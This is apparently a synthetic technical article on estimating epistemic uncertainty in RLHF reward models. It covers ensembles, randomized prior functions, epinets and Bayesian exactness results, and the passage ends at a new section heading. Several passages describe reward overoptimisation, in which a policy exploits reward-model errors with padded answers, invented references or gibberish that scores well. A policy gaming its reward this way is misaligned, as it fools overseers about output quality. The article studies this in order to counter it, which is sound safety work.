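# Randomized prior functions and epistemic neural networks for reward model uncertainty

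## Reward models and the two kinds of uncertainty

Randomized prior functions and epistemic neural networks are two related ways to build a neural network whose outputs vary where the training data don't determine the answer. The first adds a fixed random network to each of several trained copies. The second gives a network an extra random input, the epistemic index, whose value selects one plausible version of the model. Both are relevant to reward models, which score a language model's answers during its training, because a reward model gives a definite score to any text, including text unlike anything a person has judged.

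Reward models are part of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method for training language models on people's preferences. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the three usual steps. Developers first train a language model to answer questions and follow instructions. Next, the model writes two responses to the same prompt, a human rater picks the better one, and the developers fit a reward model to many such choices. Finally, a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model, now called the policy, so that its responses earn higher rewards. Developers can also repeat the steps, using the improved policy to write new responses for raters to compare.

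RLHF is now one part of a longer training process. Where a program can check the answer, as in much of mathematics, developers also train directly on whether the answer is right. RLHF remains the main tool for style and for subtler preferences that a program can't check. The human comparisons it relies on take a lot of work to collect. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) estimate that 100,000 comparisons would take more than four years of full-time work, assuming five minutes each. Even a dataset of that size covers only a small fraction of the text a language model can write.

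### From choices to rewards

The standard link between rewards and choices is the Bradley–Terry model. For a prompt x and two responses y₁ and y₂, it assumes that a rater prefers y₁ with probability

P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here r is the reward, a single number, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Training minimises the average, over all the comparisons in the dataset, of

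loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)).

Suppose the reward model gives one response a reward of 2 and the other a reward of 1. The difference is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that raters will choose the first response 73% of the time. The loss is 0.31 if the rater chooses the first response and 1.31 if the rater chooses the second. In the second case, training changes the rewards much more, pulling them closer together. Rewards of 102 and 101 would give the same probability and losses because these depend only on the difference, so the data can't determine the overall level of the rewards.

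Most reward models start from a pretrained language model. This backbone processes the prompt and response and produces a vector, the embedding, which is usually its internal state at the last token. A small network on top, the head, turns the embedding into a reward. In the simplest case the head is linear, and the reward is a weighted sum of the embedding's entries. In *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024) used a slightly larger head, with two hidden layers of 128 units, on top of Google's Gemini Nano. They froze the backbone and trained only the head on the preference data, whereas Gleave and Irving trained the whole network. Freezing the backbone limits which differences between responses the head can learn, because any head gives the same reward to two responses with the same embedding.

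The reward is only a proxy for what people want, and training optimises the policy hard against it. Overoptimisation occurs when the reward keeps rising while the quality it stands for falls. In bad cases, the policy produces gibberish that scores well. Lambert reproduces a 2022 demonstration by Bai and colleagues, who split a preference dataset in half, trained a reward model on each half, and optimised a policy against one of the two models. After about 150,000 training samples, gains on that reward model stopped carrying over to the other.

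The usual way to restrain the policy is to penalize the KL divergence between it and its starting point, which measures how far its output probabilities have moved. This penalty does not depend on how much preference data supports a given reward, and Gleave and Irving point out that it may hold the policy back on tasks far from its pretraining. An estimate of where the reward model is unreliable would allow the policy to be restrained more selectively.

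### Two reasons for an even split

A reward model that gives two responses equal rewards predicts that raters will split 50/50. Suppose a prompt asks for an explanation of a tax rule, and one response is terse and the other thorough. If a hundred raters have compared such pairs and split evenly, the prediction is correct, and another thousand ratings would only confirm it. The model might also give equal rewards to two attempted proofs in a branch of mathematics that appears nowhere in the preference data, but in this case the rewards are equal because the model lacks evidence. Competent raters might prefer one of the proofs nine times in ten, and a few ratings would reveal that preference.

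A single reward model outputs 0.5 for both the tax answers and the proofs, although the uncertainty has a different source in each case. Raters vary in their judgments of the tax answers, and this uncertainty is aleatoric because it remains however many raters answer. The uncertainty about the proofs comes from missing data, which makes it epistemic.

The Bradley–Terry model separates the two kinds of uncertainty. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods for reward models, explains that the model treats each choice as a weighted coin flip and the reward behind it as a fixed number. Rater disagreement is part of the coin flip, and any remaining uncertainty about the reward is epistemic. This is an assumption about people, and some researchers instead let the reward itself be noisy. The randomness in these choices is substantial. Dwaracherla and colleagues built a simulated rater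 from a large reward model trained on real human choices, and on average it gave the same answer to a repeated query with probability 0.62. For a single query, that would mean a split of roughly 75 to 25. The researchers think most of this variation reflects differences between raters, since one person asked the same thing twice would seldom switch.

Epistemic uncertainty about a reward is uncertainty that the right data would remove, and someone has to work out which data those are. The common definition, uncertainty that more data would remove, is too loose. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) gives a counterexample. All the training data come from one region, where the labels are fair coin flips. In a second region, a single hidden bit determines every label. Data from the first region carry no information about the bit, so the uncertainty about the second region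 stays at one bit however much of that data is collected, but one label from the second region removes it. If a small fraction η of the data comes from the second region, the number of samples needed grows as 1/η. Similarly, another million ratings of everyday chat could leave a reward model as uncertain about the two proofs as it was before.

### Ensembles

The most common way to estimate epistemic uncertainty is to train an ensemble of several models for the same task. The members of the ensemble start from different random weights. Often each member also trains on its own perturbed version of the data, which is called bootstrapping. Gleave and Irving, for instance, gave every comparison a weight of either 0 or 2, drawn at random for each member. The mean of the members' rewards serves as the reward, and their standard deviation, or a similar measure of spread, serves as the uncertainty.

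Many settings of a network's weights fit a finite dataset about equally well. A sample of these well-fitting models should give nearly the same predictions where the data are dense, because they all have to fit those data, but should disagree more where there are no data to constrain them.

If the sample is a good one, it separates the two even splits. Write p for one member's predicted probability that a rater picks the first response. The variance of the rater's choice breaks into two parts:

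total variance = variance of p across members + average of p(1 − p) across members.

The first part estimates epistemic uncertainty and the second estimates aleatoric uncertainty. For the tax answers, every member predicts 0.5, which gives 0 + 0.25. For the proofs, suppose half the members predict 0.9 and half predict 0.1. The average prediction is still 0.5 and the total is still 0.25, but the total is now 0.16 + 0.09.

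Preference comparisons do not fix the overall level of the rewards, so ensemble members can differ by a constant and show a large spread while agreeing about every comparison. For this reason, *RewardUQ* includes a term in the ensemble loss that pulls each member's rewards towards zero. Measuring the spread of preference probabilities instead, as Gleave and Irving did, avoids the problem.

Nothing guarantees that the sample is a good one. Young trained eight-member ensembles of small networks on a noisy version of the two-region problem. During training, their measured disagreement fell from 0.231 to 0.00035, while the true epistemic uncertainty stayed at 0.368. The members agreed because they had all converged on the same hedged forecast, which was the best one available. These figures do not transfer to reward models, because Young's networks train across many simulated versions of a problem,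 while a reward model trains on one fixed dataset. But they show that the training procedure can produce agreement without evidence to support it.

### Members that share a base

In reward modelling, agreement between ensemble members can be uninformative for a more ordinary reason. The members nearly always start from the same pretrained language model because pretraining is so expensive. If that backbone is frozen, they receive identical embeddings and, without bootstrapping, identical labels, so they differ only in the random initial weights of their small heads.

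Suppose the embedding encodes length and a confident tone well but barely encodes whether a cited source exists, and raters mostly chose the longer answer. Every head then learns to reward length. When the policy produces a padded response with invented references, several times longer than anything in the data, all the heads extrapolate in the same direction and give it a high reward. The spread of their scores is small, so anyone who treats spread as uncertainty will think the high reward is well founded.

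Fine-tuning the whole network lets the members differ more, though perhaps not enough. Gleave and Irving did this and still found that the spread was only weakly related to the reward model's error. They suspected that the members were too alike, and conjectured that a reward model has to stay close to its pretrained base to learn from so few comparisons, which removes the diversity. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) similarly found that reward models from one pretraining run overestimated the same outputs.

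A little algebra shows how much this can hide. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, consider the case in which each member's error is the sum of a part c that all members share and an independent part u of its own. With J members,

variance of the averaged reward's error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J,

expected disagreement = ((J − 1)/J) · Var(u).

The shared error c contributes to the error of the averaged reward but not to the members' disagreement. In an ensemble of ten members with Var(c) = 1 and Var(u) = 0.1, the averaged reward has an error variance of 1.01 and the disagreement is 0.09. If instead Var(c) = 0 and Var(u) = 1, the error variance drops to 0.1 and the disagreement rises to 0.9. The first ensemble therefore looks ten times more certain, although its error variance is about ten times larger. Processing the scores differently cannot recover c, because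 the scores stay the same if a response's true quality rises by some amount and every member's error falls by the same amount. Detecting a shared error requires outside information, such as new human ratings, or a further assumption about the errors.

A common pretrained base is only one source of shared error. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) point out in *Position* that ensembles measure variance but miss bias, the error that remains after averaging over members. In their example, the members train from scratch on a one-dimensional curve, and regularisation keeps all of them from fitting its steepest stretch. The members' predictions vary little there, and the error is counted as aleatoric uncertainty even though the data in that stretch have almost no noise.

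Prior networks and epistemic indices are designed to restore some of the variation that a shared base suppresses. Whether the added variation is large where the reward is wrong is a separate question, and the answer may depend on what the variation is used for.

### What the spread is for

One use is choosing which comparisons to send to raters. Labels are expensive, so they should go to comparisons whose outcome the existing data leave uncertain. Dwaracherla and colleagues, for example, generate 100 candidate responses to a prompt, and one of their methods sends raters the pair whose predicted preference varies most. This method depends only on how the pairs rank, so multiplying every spread by ten would not change which pair it picks. The spread must exclude rater disagreement, though, or labels will go to pairs like the two tax answers, where they add little information. A bad choice uses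 up one label, which still adds to the data.

The other use of uncertainty is to distrust high scores. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) describes this as pessimism, which lowers the effective reward wherever the reward model is uncertain. A simple version subtracts a multiple of the spread from the mean reward. Suppose response A has a mean reward of 3.0 and a spread of 1.5, and response B has a mean reward of 2.5 and a spread of 0.2. Subtracting the full spread leaves 1.5 for A and 2.3 for B, so B wins. Subtracting only a tenth of the spread leaves 2.85 for A and 2.48 for B, so A wins. The size of the spread now matters as well as the ranking, and someone has to set the multiplier.

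Shared errors also do more damage in policy training than in active learning. If all the members overrate A in the same way and its spread is 0.1, A still scores 2.9 and wins even under the full penalty. Policy training favors such responses. Afrin and Shihab bound the expected overestimate of the winner's quality when a system picks the highest-scoring of K candidates. Their bound grows with √(log K), and adding members does not shrink the part that comes from shared error. Active learning sends responses selected by their spread to a rater, but policy training uses a response with a high reward and a small spread directly in the update, so no rater can catch the mistake.

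## How prior networks and epistemic indices make reward models differ

Reward heads on one frozen backbone tend to agree after training on the same comparisons, sometimes even about responses unlike anything in the data. A prior network adds differences between them. Its weights stay fixed at their random starting values, so its effect disappears only if a trainable network beside it learns to cancel it. That network learns only from data, so the differences remain where there are no data.

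Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018) proposed the design in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* for a different problem, exploring an environment where rewards are rare. If every reward so far has been zero, an ordinary ensemble may learn to predict zero everywhere, which gives an agent following its predictions no reason to try anything new. Adding a different random function to each member makes some members predict high rewards in places the agent has never visited, which gives it a reason to go there.

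### Adding a fixed random network

The procedure produces K members. For each member k, the developer carries out four steps:

1. Draw random starting weights for a trainable network f_k.
2. Draw a second random network p_k, the prior network, and fix its weights for good.
3. Optionally, make a separate version of the training data by bootstrapping.
4. Train f_k so that the sum f_k(x) + β·p_k(x) fits the data, changing only the weights of f_k.

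The member's prediction is the whole sum, both during training and afterwards. The number β is the prior scale, which the developer chooses.

A small example shows why the members agree on the data and differ elsewhere. Suppose a reward depends on two features of an answer, thoroughness and length, and both networks are linear, so each is a pair of weights. Raters have compared only answers of equal length, and chose an answer one unit more thorough 73% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this fixes the reward's weight on thoroughness at 1, but the data contain no information about its weight on length. The trainable weights start at zero, and β is 1.

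| | Member 1: thoroughness | Member 1: length | Member 2: thoroughness | Member 2: length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior weight | 0.8 | 1.2 | −0.5 | −0.9 |
| Trained weight | 0.2 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Sum | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.0 | −0.9 |

Each trainable part learns the difference between its prior and the weight that fits the data, which is 0.2 in member 1 and 1.5 in member 2. The comparisons don't affect the trainable weight for length, so it stays at zero and the summed weight equals the prior's. If two answers are equally thorough but one is a unit longer, member 1 predicts that raters will choose the longer one 77% of the time, and member 2 predicts 29%. Without priors, both members would have weights of 1 and 0 and would predict 50%.

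Priors also matter when the data cover a feature but cannot separate it from another one. Suppose that in every comparison the more thorough answer was also longer by the same amount. The data then fix the sum of the two weights at 1 but not how it is divided between them. If training makes the smallest change that fits the data, it lowers both of member 1's prior weights by 0.5, to 0.3 for thoroughness and 0.7 for length. It raises both of member 2's by 1.2, to 0.7 and 0.3. A padded answer that is five units longer and no more thorough gains 3.5 in reward from member 1 and 1.5 from member 2. Two members without priors would split the weight equally and both add 2.5, so the ensemble would show no uncertainty. With priors the members disagree, but the padding still gains 2.5 on average, with a standard deviation of 1. A penalty on the standard deviation would need a multiplier above 2.5 to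 make padding reduce the reward.

When a neural network f_k changes to fit the data, its output also changes on nearby inputs, so the spread grows gradually with distance from the data. How quickly it grows depends on how f_k and p_k each generalise. If training on a small region made f_k match −β·p_k everywhere, the prior would have no effect even far from the data. The design therefore relies on f_k being able to cancel the prior on the data without cancelling it much beyond the data. Osband and colleagues proved that the procedure gives the correct Bayesian spread for linear models with Gaussian noise, and they treat that result as a sanity check for deep networks.

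### The prior scale

In the example with answers of equal length, the members' disagreement about length is proportional to β. With β at 0.1, their weights on length would be 0.12 and −0.09, and they would give the longer answer a 53% and a 48% chance of being preferred. With β at 10, the weights would be 12 and −9, and the members would be almost certain of opposite outcomes. The training data fit equally well in all three cases because the trained weights on thoroughness adjust for the prior's contribution.

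The training loss therefore doesn't help developers choose β, so they have to tune it on something else, such as held-out predictions or performance on the final task. Held-out comparisons from the same source as the training data mostly fall in the region that the training data already cover. They can show that β is too large for the trainable network to cancel the prior, but they help little in deciding how large the disagreement should be on responses that neither set contains.

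In a simulated pole swing-up task, Osband and colleagues found that agents with a small prior scale β soon settled on standing still and never earned a reward, while agents with a large β took longer to overcome the effect of their priors. If changing β only multiplies every spread by the same factor, a poor choice would distort a reward penalty based on the spread but would not change the ranking used to choose which comparisons to label.

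### When the trainable part cannot cancel the prior

If the weight penalty is too heavy, training is too short or the network is too small, f_k may not cancel its prior where there are data. Suppose a penalty in the equal-length example lets each trainable part close only half of the gap between the prior and the data. Member 1 then ends with a weight of 0.9 on thoroughness and member 2 with 0.25, so they predict 71% and 56% for a comparison whose true rate is 73%.

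The members disagree about a question that the data have settled, and their average prediction, about 64%, is too low. If the cause is a small network, more comparisons will not help. A system that sends raters the pairs with the largest spread would keep choosing pairs like this and waste labels on them, much as with the two tax answers.

Even if training cancels each prior perfectly on the data, a finite set of priors does not average to zero elsewhere. The two members' weights on length average 0.15, so their mean reward slightly favours longer answers although no rater has expressed that preference. With K independent priors whose outputs have mean zero and standard deviation s, the leftover in the mean is typically about β·s/√K where there are no data. For β·s = 1, that is about 0.32 with ten members and 0.1 with a hundred. A policy trained on the mean reward could exploit this leftover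 as it exploits any other error.

One way around this is to take the reward from a head without a prior and use the other members only for the spread. The reward model in *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) includes such a head alongside an ensemble with priors.

### What bootstrapping adds

Dwaracherla, Wen and colleagues (2022), in *Ensembles for Uncertainty Estimation*, bootstrapped with the same random weights of 0 or 2 as Gleave and Irving, and kept them fixed throughout training. Each ensemble member trains on about half of the examples and counts each of them twice. In a milder version, each member keeps an example with probability p and gives it weight 1/p, so with p = 0.9 a member loses only a tenth of the data. Developers can instead add random noise to numerical targets, as in regression, but this doesn't work for a rater's choice between two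 responses because the choice is binary.

The resulting spread shrinks as the number of labels grows. Suppose ten raters compared two responses and seven chose the first. One member's half of the ratings might include four of the seven and one of the three, giving the first response an 80% share. Another's might include three of each, giving it 50%. Over many members, the standard deviation of this share is about 0.17, somewhat above the standard error of 0.145 for a proportion estimated from ten ratings. With a thousand ratings and the same split, both figures would be about 0.0145. Members that fit identical data with no other source of variation would all estimate 70% in both cases.

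Bootstrapping cannot produce an outcome that the data do not contain. Osband and colleagues illustrated this with eleven points on a line between −1 and 1, where the target was 0 for the first ten points and 5 for the last. They fitted ensembles of networks with two hidden layers of 20 units. Networks that differed only in their starting weights fitted the points exactly and made nearly identical predictions everywhere, even far outside the data. Bootstrapped networks made different predictions to the right of the data, because some had been trained without the one point with a target of 5. To the left, every resampled dataset contained only zeros, and the networks all predicted zero however far they extrapolated.

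Preference data can have the same gap. If raters chose the longer answer in every comparison, every bootstrapped version of the data also favours length. A prior network does not depend on the labels, so it can still make the members differ about answers far longer than any in the data. Bootstrapping and priors therefore cover different causes of uncertainty, and developers can combine them. Dwaracherla and colleagues found that adding bootstrapping to well-tuned priors helped most when some inputs had much noisier labels than others.

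### Pulling each member towards its starting weights

The other common way to keep members apart uses no second network. Each member trains with the loss

loss for member k = data loss + λ·‖θ_k − θ_k⁰‖²,

where θ_k stands for the member's current weights, θ_k⁰ for its own random starting weights, and λ for the strength of the pull. An ordinary weight penalty, λ·‖θ_k‖², pulls every member towards the same point, zero, and so works against diversity. Here each member has its own target.

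For a linear model, this is the same design as an additive prior. If a member's current weights are θ_k⁰ + δ_k, its output is θ_k⁰·x + δ_k·x and the penalty is λ·‖δ_k‖². The term θ_k⁰·x is a fixed random function, like a prior network, and δ_k·x is a trainable function with an ordinary weight penalty. Two members that started at the prior weights in the table and trained with a small λ would finish with the same sums.

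The equivalence does not hold in deep networks. A reward head has hundreds of thousands of weights and a single output, and some small changes in the weights alter the reward a great deal while some large ones hardly affect it. Pulling the weights toward their starting point therefore controls the reward only indirectly, whereas an additive prior acts on the reward itself. Osband and colleagues suggest that this is a major reason why additive priors did far better in their exploration experiments, where pulling the weights gave little or no benefit.

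The starting weights also affect how well the members train. Standard initialisation methods choose the size of the weights to make training work, and that size may not produce a sensible amount of disagreement. Dwaracherla, Lu and colleagues (2020) point out in *Hypermodels for Exploration* that members would need large starting weights to disagree widely, and that gradient descent from such weights is often too slow to be practical. With an additive prior, the prior can be large to create disagreement while the trainable network starts small so that it trains well.

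Published reward models nonetheless use both designs. The 2024 reward model from Dwaracherla and colleagues, a ten-member ensemble, uses the pull. To deal with the problem of size, they tried values of 0.1, 1 and 10 for an output scale that controls how far apart the members are. The ensemble of heads in *RewardUQ* also uses the pull, while the 2026 model from Asghari and colleagues uses the additive design. Results from an ensemble with the pull are evidence about prior networks only to the extent that the linear equivalence carries over, and the exploration experiments suggest it may not carry over well.

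The pull should also weaken as data accumulate, or members will keep disagreeing about questions that many raters have answered. Dwaracherla and colleagues divide λ by the number of comparisons collected so far. The loss in *RewardUQ* averages over the comparisons and keeps the pull's weight constant, so the same λ has as much influence with 100,000 comparisons as with 1,000. That is acceptable for a dataset of fixed size, where a developer can tune λ once, but it would be a poor choice for one that keeps growing.

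Without any of these devices, random starting weights may contribute nothing. Dwaracherla and colleagues showed this for linear regression, where members with the same data and the same weight penalty all reach the same solution. The same is true of a linear reward head on a frozen embedding, because the Bradley–Terry loss plus an ordinary weight penalty has a single minimum, and every member reaches it if trained for long enough. Several published reward models use ensembles of linear heads, which need bootstrapped data, weight penalties that pull each member toward a different target, or additive priors to disagree.

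### The epistemic index

An ensemble is a list of separate models, and its cost grows with the length of the list. Osband, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *Epistemic Neural Networks*, introduced a more general description that does not require a list. An epistemic neural network (ENN) consists of

- a function f_θ(x, z), which takes an epistemic index z as well as the ordinary input x, and
- a reference distribution P_Z, from which to draw z.

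The weights θ are the same for every index. With x held fixed, the variation in the output as z changes represents epistemic uncertainty.

An ensemble of K networks is an epistemic neural network (ENN). In *Fine-Tuning Language Models via Epistemic Neural Networks*, Osband, Asghari and colleagues (2023) write it as f_θ(x, z) = f_θz(x), with z drawn uniformly from the numbers 1 to K. The index z is a member's number, so drawing an index picks a member at random, and θ contains the weights of all the members. An ordinary network is also an ENN, but its output does not depend on z, so it represents no epistemic uncertainty.

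For a reward model, the index has to stay the same for both responses in a comparison. The predicted preference at index z is

P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x, z) = σ(r(x, y₁, z) − r(x, y₂, z)).

In the example with answers of equal length, member 1 assigns a reward of 3.4 to an answer with a thoroughness of 1 and a length of 2, and member 2 assigns it −0.8. The answer should win half the time against an exact copy of itself, and it does when either index is used for both copies. If each copy had its own index, their rewards could differ by as much as 4.2, and the predicted probability that one copy beats the other would then be close to 1. Each index therefore selects one complete reward function, and the uncertainty is about which one is right.

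The definition of an epistemic neural network (ENN) doesn't restrict how the output varies with the index z. A network still counts as an ENN if its reward varies widely with z on familiar answers and stays constant on unfamiliar ones. Whether the variation reflects uncertainty depends on the architecture, the prior and the training.

Hypermodels were an earlier step beyond the ensemble. In *Hypermodels for Exploration*, a function turns the index into a full set of weights for a base model. The linear version computes these weights as a + B·z, where the index z is a vector of Gaussian random numbers, and the vector a and matrix B are learned. Each new z gives another model. B needs one row for every weight in the base model and one column for every entry of z, so a head with 500,000 weights and an index of ten numbers needs five million entries in B, about as many as the weights in ten separate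 heads. An unconstrained matrix of this kind would be impractical for the weights of a whole language model.

### The epinet

The epinet avoids that cost by leaving the weights of the base model alone and adding a small correction to its output. For a reward model, write φ for the embedding of a prompt and response. The full reward is

r(x, y, z) = μ(x, y) + g_L(φ, z) + g_P(φ, z).

The base reward μ comes from the ordinary reward model and does not depend on the index. The learnable part g_L is a small network whose output usually starts close to zero. The prior part g_P is a random network whose weights never change. These two networks make up the epinet and are related in the same way as f_k and p_k in the ensemble.

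Osband and colleagues use this form for the learnable part:

g_L(φ, z) = MLP([φ, z]) · z.

The brackets mean that the embedding and the index z are joined into one vector. The MLP, a small network with one or two hidden layers, takes this vector and outputs another of the same length as z. The dot product of that output with z is a single number, the correction to the reward. The entries of z are independent draws from a standard Gaussian, with 8 entries in the smallest experiments and 30 in the largest. At z = 0 the dot product is zero, so this learnable part adds nothing to the reward.

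The prior can have the same form with different random weights, or it can consist of one small random network per entry of z, with outputs q₁(φ), q₂(φ) and so on. The second version adds α·(q₁z₁ + q₂z₂ + …) to the reward, where α is the prior scale. This makes the initial spread easy to calculate. Because the entries of z are independent and have variance 1, the reward has a standard deviation of α·√(q₁² + q₂² + …) across indices before training. The average reward over indices is exactly the base reward, so this prior does not add the random offset that a finite ensemble has.

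With α = 1 and a three-entry index z, prior outputs of 0.6, −0.3 and 0.2 for one response give its reward a standard deviation of √0.49 = 0.7. If the outputs for a second response to the same prompt are 0.6, −0.3 and −0.1, its reward has a standard deviation of about 0.68. The difference between the two rewards has a standard deviation of only 0.3, because the first two entries of z shift both rewards equally and cancel. The preference between two responses can therefore be fairly certain even when their rewards are very uncertain.

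#### How training works

Training uses gradients to adjust each weight. The epinet takes φ as an input, so by default its gradients would also change the backbone that produces φ. A stop-gradient blocks this by treating φ as a constant when computing the epinet's gradients, although the backbone can still learn through the base reward μ. Osband and colleagues report that training with the stop-gradient more reliably produced models that performed well on new data. They could also add an epinet to a pretrained image classifier, freeze the classifier and train only g_L.

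Each training step takes a batch of examples and a few random indices, computes the ordinary loss at each index, and averages the results. For preference data, the quantity to minimise is

average over z of −log σ(r(x, chosen, z) − r(x, rejected, z)), plus a weight penalty.

No term in this loss rewards disagreement. The loss pushes the model to fit the observed choices at every index, so on familiar comparisons g_L learns to cancel the part of the prior that affects the difference between the two rewards. On unfamiliar comparisons, nothing forces g_L to do this, so the variation from g_P can survive. A few indices per step are enough in practice. Osband and colleagues drew five in their work on ImageNet, a large image dataset, and ten when they fine-tuned BERT, a language model with about 100 million parameters.

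A Gaussian index has infinitely many values, so a developer cannot bootstrap by flipping a coin for each one. Instead, the developer assigns each training example i a random unit vector c_i. The loss at index z includes example i only if c_i · z exceeds a threshold, which the developer sets to exclude a chosen fraction of the data at each index. When the fraction is one half, the threshold is zero, and the losses at z and −z include opposite halves of the examples. The losses at similar indices include similar data, so the reward can vary smoothly with the index.

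#### The cost compared with an ensemble

An ensemble of complete models has to run every member on each input. With an epinet, the base model runs once per input, and only the small added network runs for each index. In their image experiments, Osband and colleagues evaluated 1,000 indices per input, and the epinet still accounted for less than half of the total computation. The base model and epinet together had fewer parameters than two members of the comparison ensemble.

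They compared the epinet with ensembles of complete networks, but reward models often already share a backbone, which changes the comparison. In this example, the backbone has 9 billion parameters and produces an embedding of 4,000 numbers, and each head has two hidden layers of 128 units. The epinet has a ten-number index, two hidden layers of 50 units, and a prior of the same shape as its learnable part. Ignoring minor terms, the computational requirements are as follows.

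| Design | Parameters besides one backbone | Backbone passes per response | Versions of the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten complete reward models | 81 billion | 10 | 10 |
| Ten heads on one backbone | 5.3 million | 1 | 10 |
| Ten heads, each with a prior of equal size | 10.6 million | 1 | 10 |
| One head with an epinet | 0.9 million | 1 | unlimited |

Nearly all of the saving comes from sharing the backbone. Ten heads with priors add about eleven times as many parameters as the epinet, but both amounts are around a thousandth of the backbone or less. For a reward head, the epinet's main advantage is that it can produce unlimited versions, and an ensemble of heads remains a small and simple alternative. The epinet's versions are not independent, though, because they all come from the same small set of weights, so a thousand indices provide less variety than a thousand separately trained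 heads.

### What a prior on a reward head can detect

A prior ensemble attached to a reward model takes the embedding φ as input instead of x, so member k's reward is f_k(φ) + β·p_k(φ). The epinet works the same way, and Osband and colleagues attached theirs to the last hidden layer of BERT. In all of these designs, the prior receives only the embedding.

This limits what the added disagreement can reveal. A prior, like any other head, gives the same output to two responses with the same embedding, so the difference between their rewards has zero spread across the members. For the padded answer with invented references, a random network can make the members' rewards respond differently to length, but not to whether the sources exist if the backbone has discarded that information. For a linear prior with weight vector w, the difference between the outputs for two responses is w·(φ₁ − φ₂),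 so a small distance between embeddings gives a small initial disagreement unless β is very large. The initial disagreement therefore depends on distance in the embedding, which may have little to do with how differently people would judge the two responses.

A prior could take the original input instead. In the ImageNet experiments of Osband and colleagues, part of the prior consisted of small random networks that took the image itself, while the learnable part took only the index and the features from the classifier's last layer. The drawback is that if two images have the same features but different prior outputs, the learnable part cannot cancel both, so some disagreement will remain however many labels the developer collects. A random network that took the text of a response as input would create the same problem on a frozen reward backbone. Two answers that differed only in wording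 might have different prior outputs, and the head could not remove the difference.

*RewardUQ* lists reward model designs that let members differ more by giving each one its own low-rank adapters, which are small trainable additions inside the backbone. Each member then produces its own embedding and can in principle pick up information that the others lose. This requires a backbone pass per member, and all the members still start from the same pretrained weights.

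In the design from Asghari and colleagues, the head without a prior trains together with the backbone. The backbone then stays frozen while the trainable members of the ensemble update, and the prior networks never update. A prior's weights therefore stay constant, but its output on a given answer changes as the backbone's training changes that answer's embedding. This is an inference from the architecture, and Asghari and colleagues do not report measuring the effect.

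In the linear example, suppose that backbone training raises the length entry in an answer's embedding from 1.0 to 1.3. The two priors' contributions from length change from 1.2 and −0.9 to 1.56 and −1.17, so the gap between the members grows by 30%, although raters have given no new information about length. If the embeddings grow or shrink overall, so does the effective prior scale, and a β that suited the start of training may not suit the end. In a neural network, the trainable members would also have to relearn part of the cancellation after each change in the backbone. Until they did, some of the prior would cause disagreement about familiar answers.

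The change in the prior's output during training could also help. As the backbone trains on preferences, its embedding may come to separate answers that raters treat differently, and the output of a fixed random network on top would then start to vary with those differences. Freezing the backbone keeps the prior's output for each answer constant, but it also fixes which differences between answers the prior can reflect.

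## What can be proved about the spread, and what preference data change

Prior networks make the ensemble's members disagree, but the disagreement could be too large or too small. The usual standard is that the members should behave like random draws from the Bayesian posterior. A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, which is a probability distribution over possible reward functions, and updates it to favour the functions that fit the data. The updated distribution is the posterior. Ensembles with prior networks meet this standard exactly in one simple setting.

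### Exact draws in a linear model

Suppose each label is a number, y = w·x + noise, where x is a vector of features, w is an unknown vector of weights, and the noise is Gaussian with variance v. Before any data arrive, each weight has a Gaussian prior with mean zero and variance v₀. After n examples the posterior is also Gaussian, with covariance

C = (x₁x₁ᵀ/v + … + xₙxₙᵀ/v + I/v₀)⁻¹.

The expression in brackets is the precision, the inverse of the variance. Each example adds precision along its own features, and the prior adds 1/v₀ in every direction.

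In the paper that introduced prior functions, Osband and colleagues proved that an ordinary fitting procedure produces draws from this posterior. For each member, the developer adds fresh Gaussian noise of variance v to every label, which gives ỹᵢ, and draws random weights w̃ from the prior. Either of two optimisation problems then gives the member's weights:

- Choose w to minimise the sum over examples of (ỹᵢ − w·xᵢ)², plus (v/v₀)·‖w − w̃‖².
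- Choose u to minimise the sum over examples of (ỹᵢ − (w̃ + u)·xᵢ)², plus (v/v₀)·‖u‖², and use w̃ + u as the weights.

These are the pull and the additive prior, and substituting w = w̃ + u turns one into the other. Setting the derivative to zero gives the solution

w = C·(ỹ₁x₁/v + … + ỹₙxₙ/v + w̃/v₀).

This is a linear function of Gaussian variables, so it is Gaussian, and we only need to check its mean and covariance. The added noise and w̃ both have mean zero, so its mean is the posterior mean. For the covariance, the label noise contributes the sum of the xᵢxᵢᵀ/v and the prior draw contributes I/v₀. These add up to C⁻¹, so the members' covariance is C·C⁻¹·C = C.

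Suppose the prior and label noise variances are both 1, and the developer has nine examples that each measure one unit of thoroughness and none that measure length. The precision is 1 + 9 = 10 for thoroughness and 1 for length, so the posterior variances are 0.1 and 1. A member's weight on thoroughness is the sum of nine noisy labels and one prior weight, divided by 10. Across members, label noise contributes 0.09 to this weight's variance and the prior contributes 0.01. For length, each member keeps its prior weight.

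### What the prior scale decides

If the developer raises the prior variance from 1 to 4, the variance for thoroughness rises only from 0.1 to 1/9.25, or about 0.108, because the nine labels largely determine it. The variance for length rises from 1 to 4, because it depends only on the developer's choice. If people's actual preferences about length have variance 4 and the developer chose 1, the ensemble understates the expected squared error for length by a factor of four, and nothing in the dataset can reveal this.

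The prior scale can also change which comparison looks most uncertain, because it does not multiply every spread by the same factor. For example, one pair of answers might differ by four units of thoroughness and another by one unit of length. With a prior variance of 1, the variances of the two reward differences are 1.6 and 1, so a system that labels the most uncertain pair picks the first. With a prior variance of 4, they are 1.73 and 4, so it picks the second. Choosing comparisons to label therefore still depends on the scale, though less than penalising rewards does.

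A single scale also treats every unmeasured feature alike. Raters may care a lot about length and hardly at all about British or American spelling, but if the data contain nothing about either, a prior with equal variances gives both the same spread. The exactness result guarantees correct uncertainty on average over problems drawn from the prior, but the problem at hand may not resemble those.

### The cost of leaving out bootstrapping

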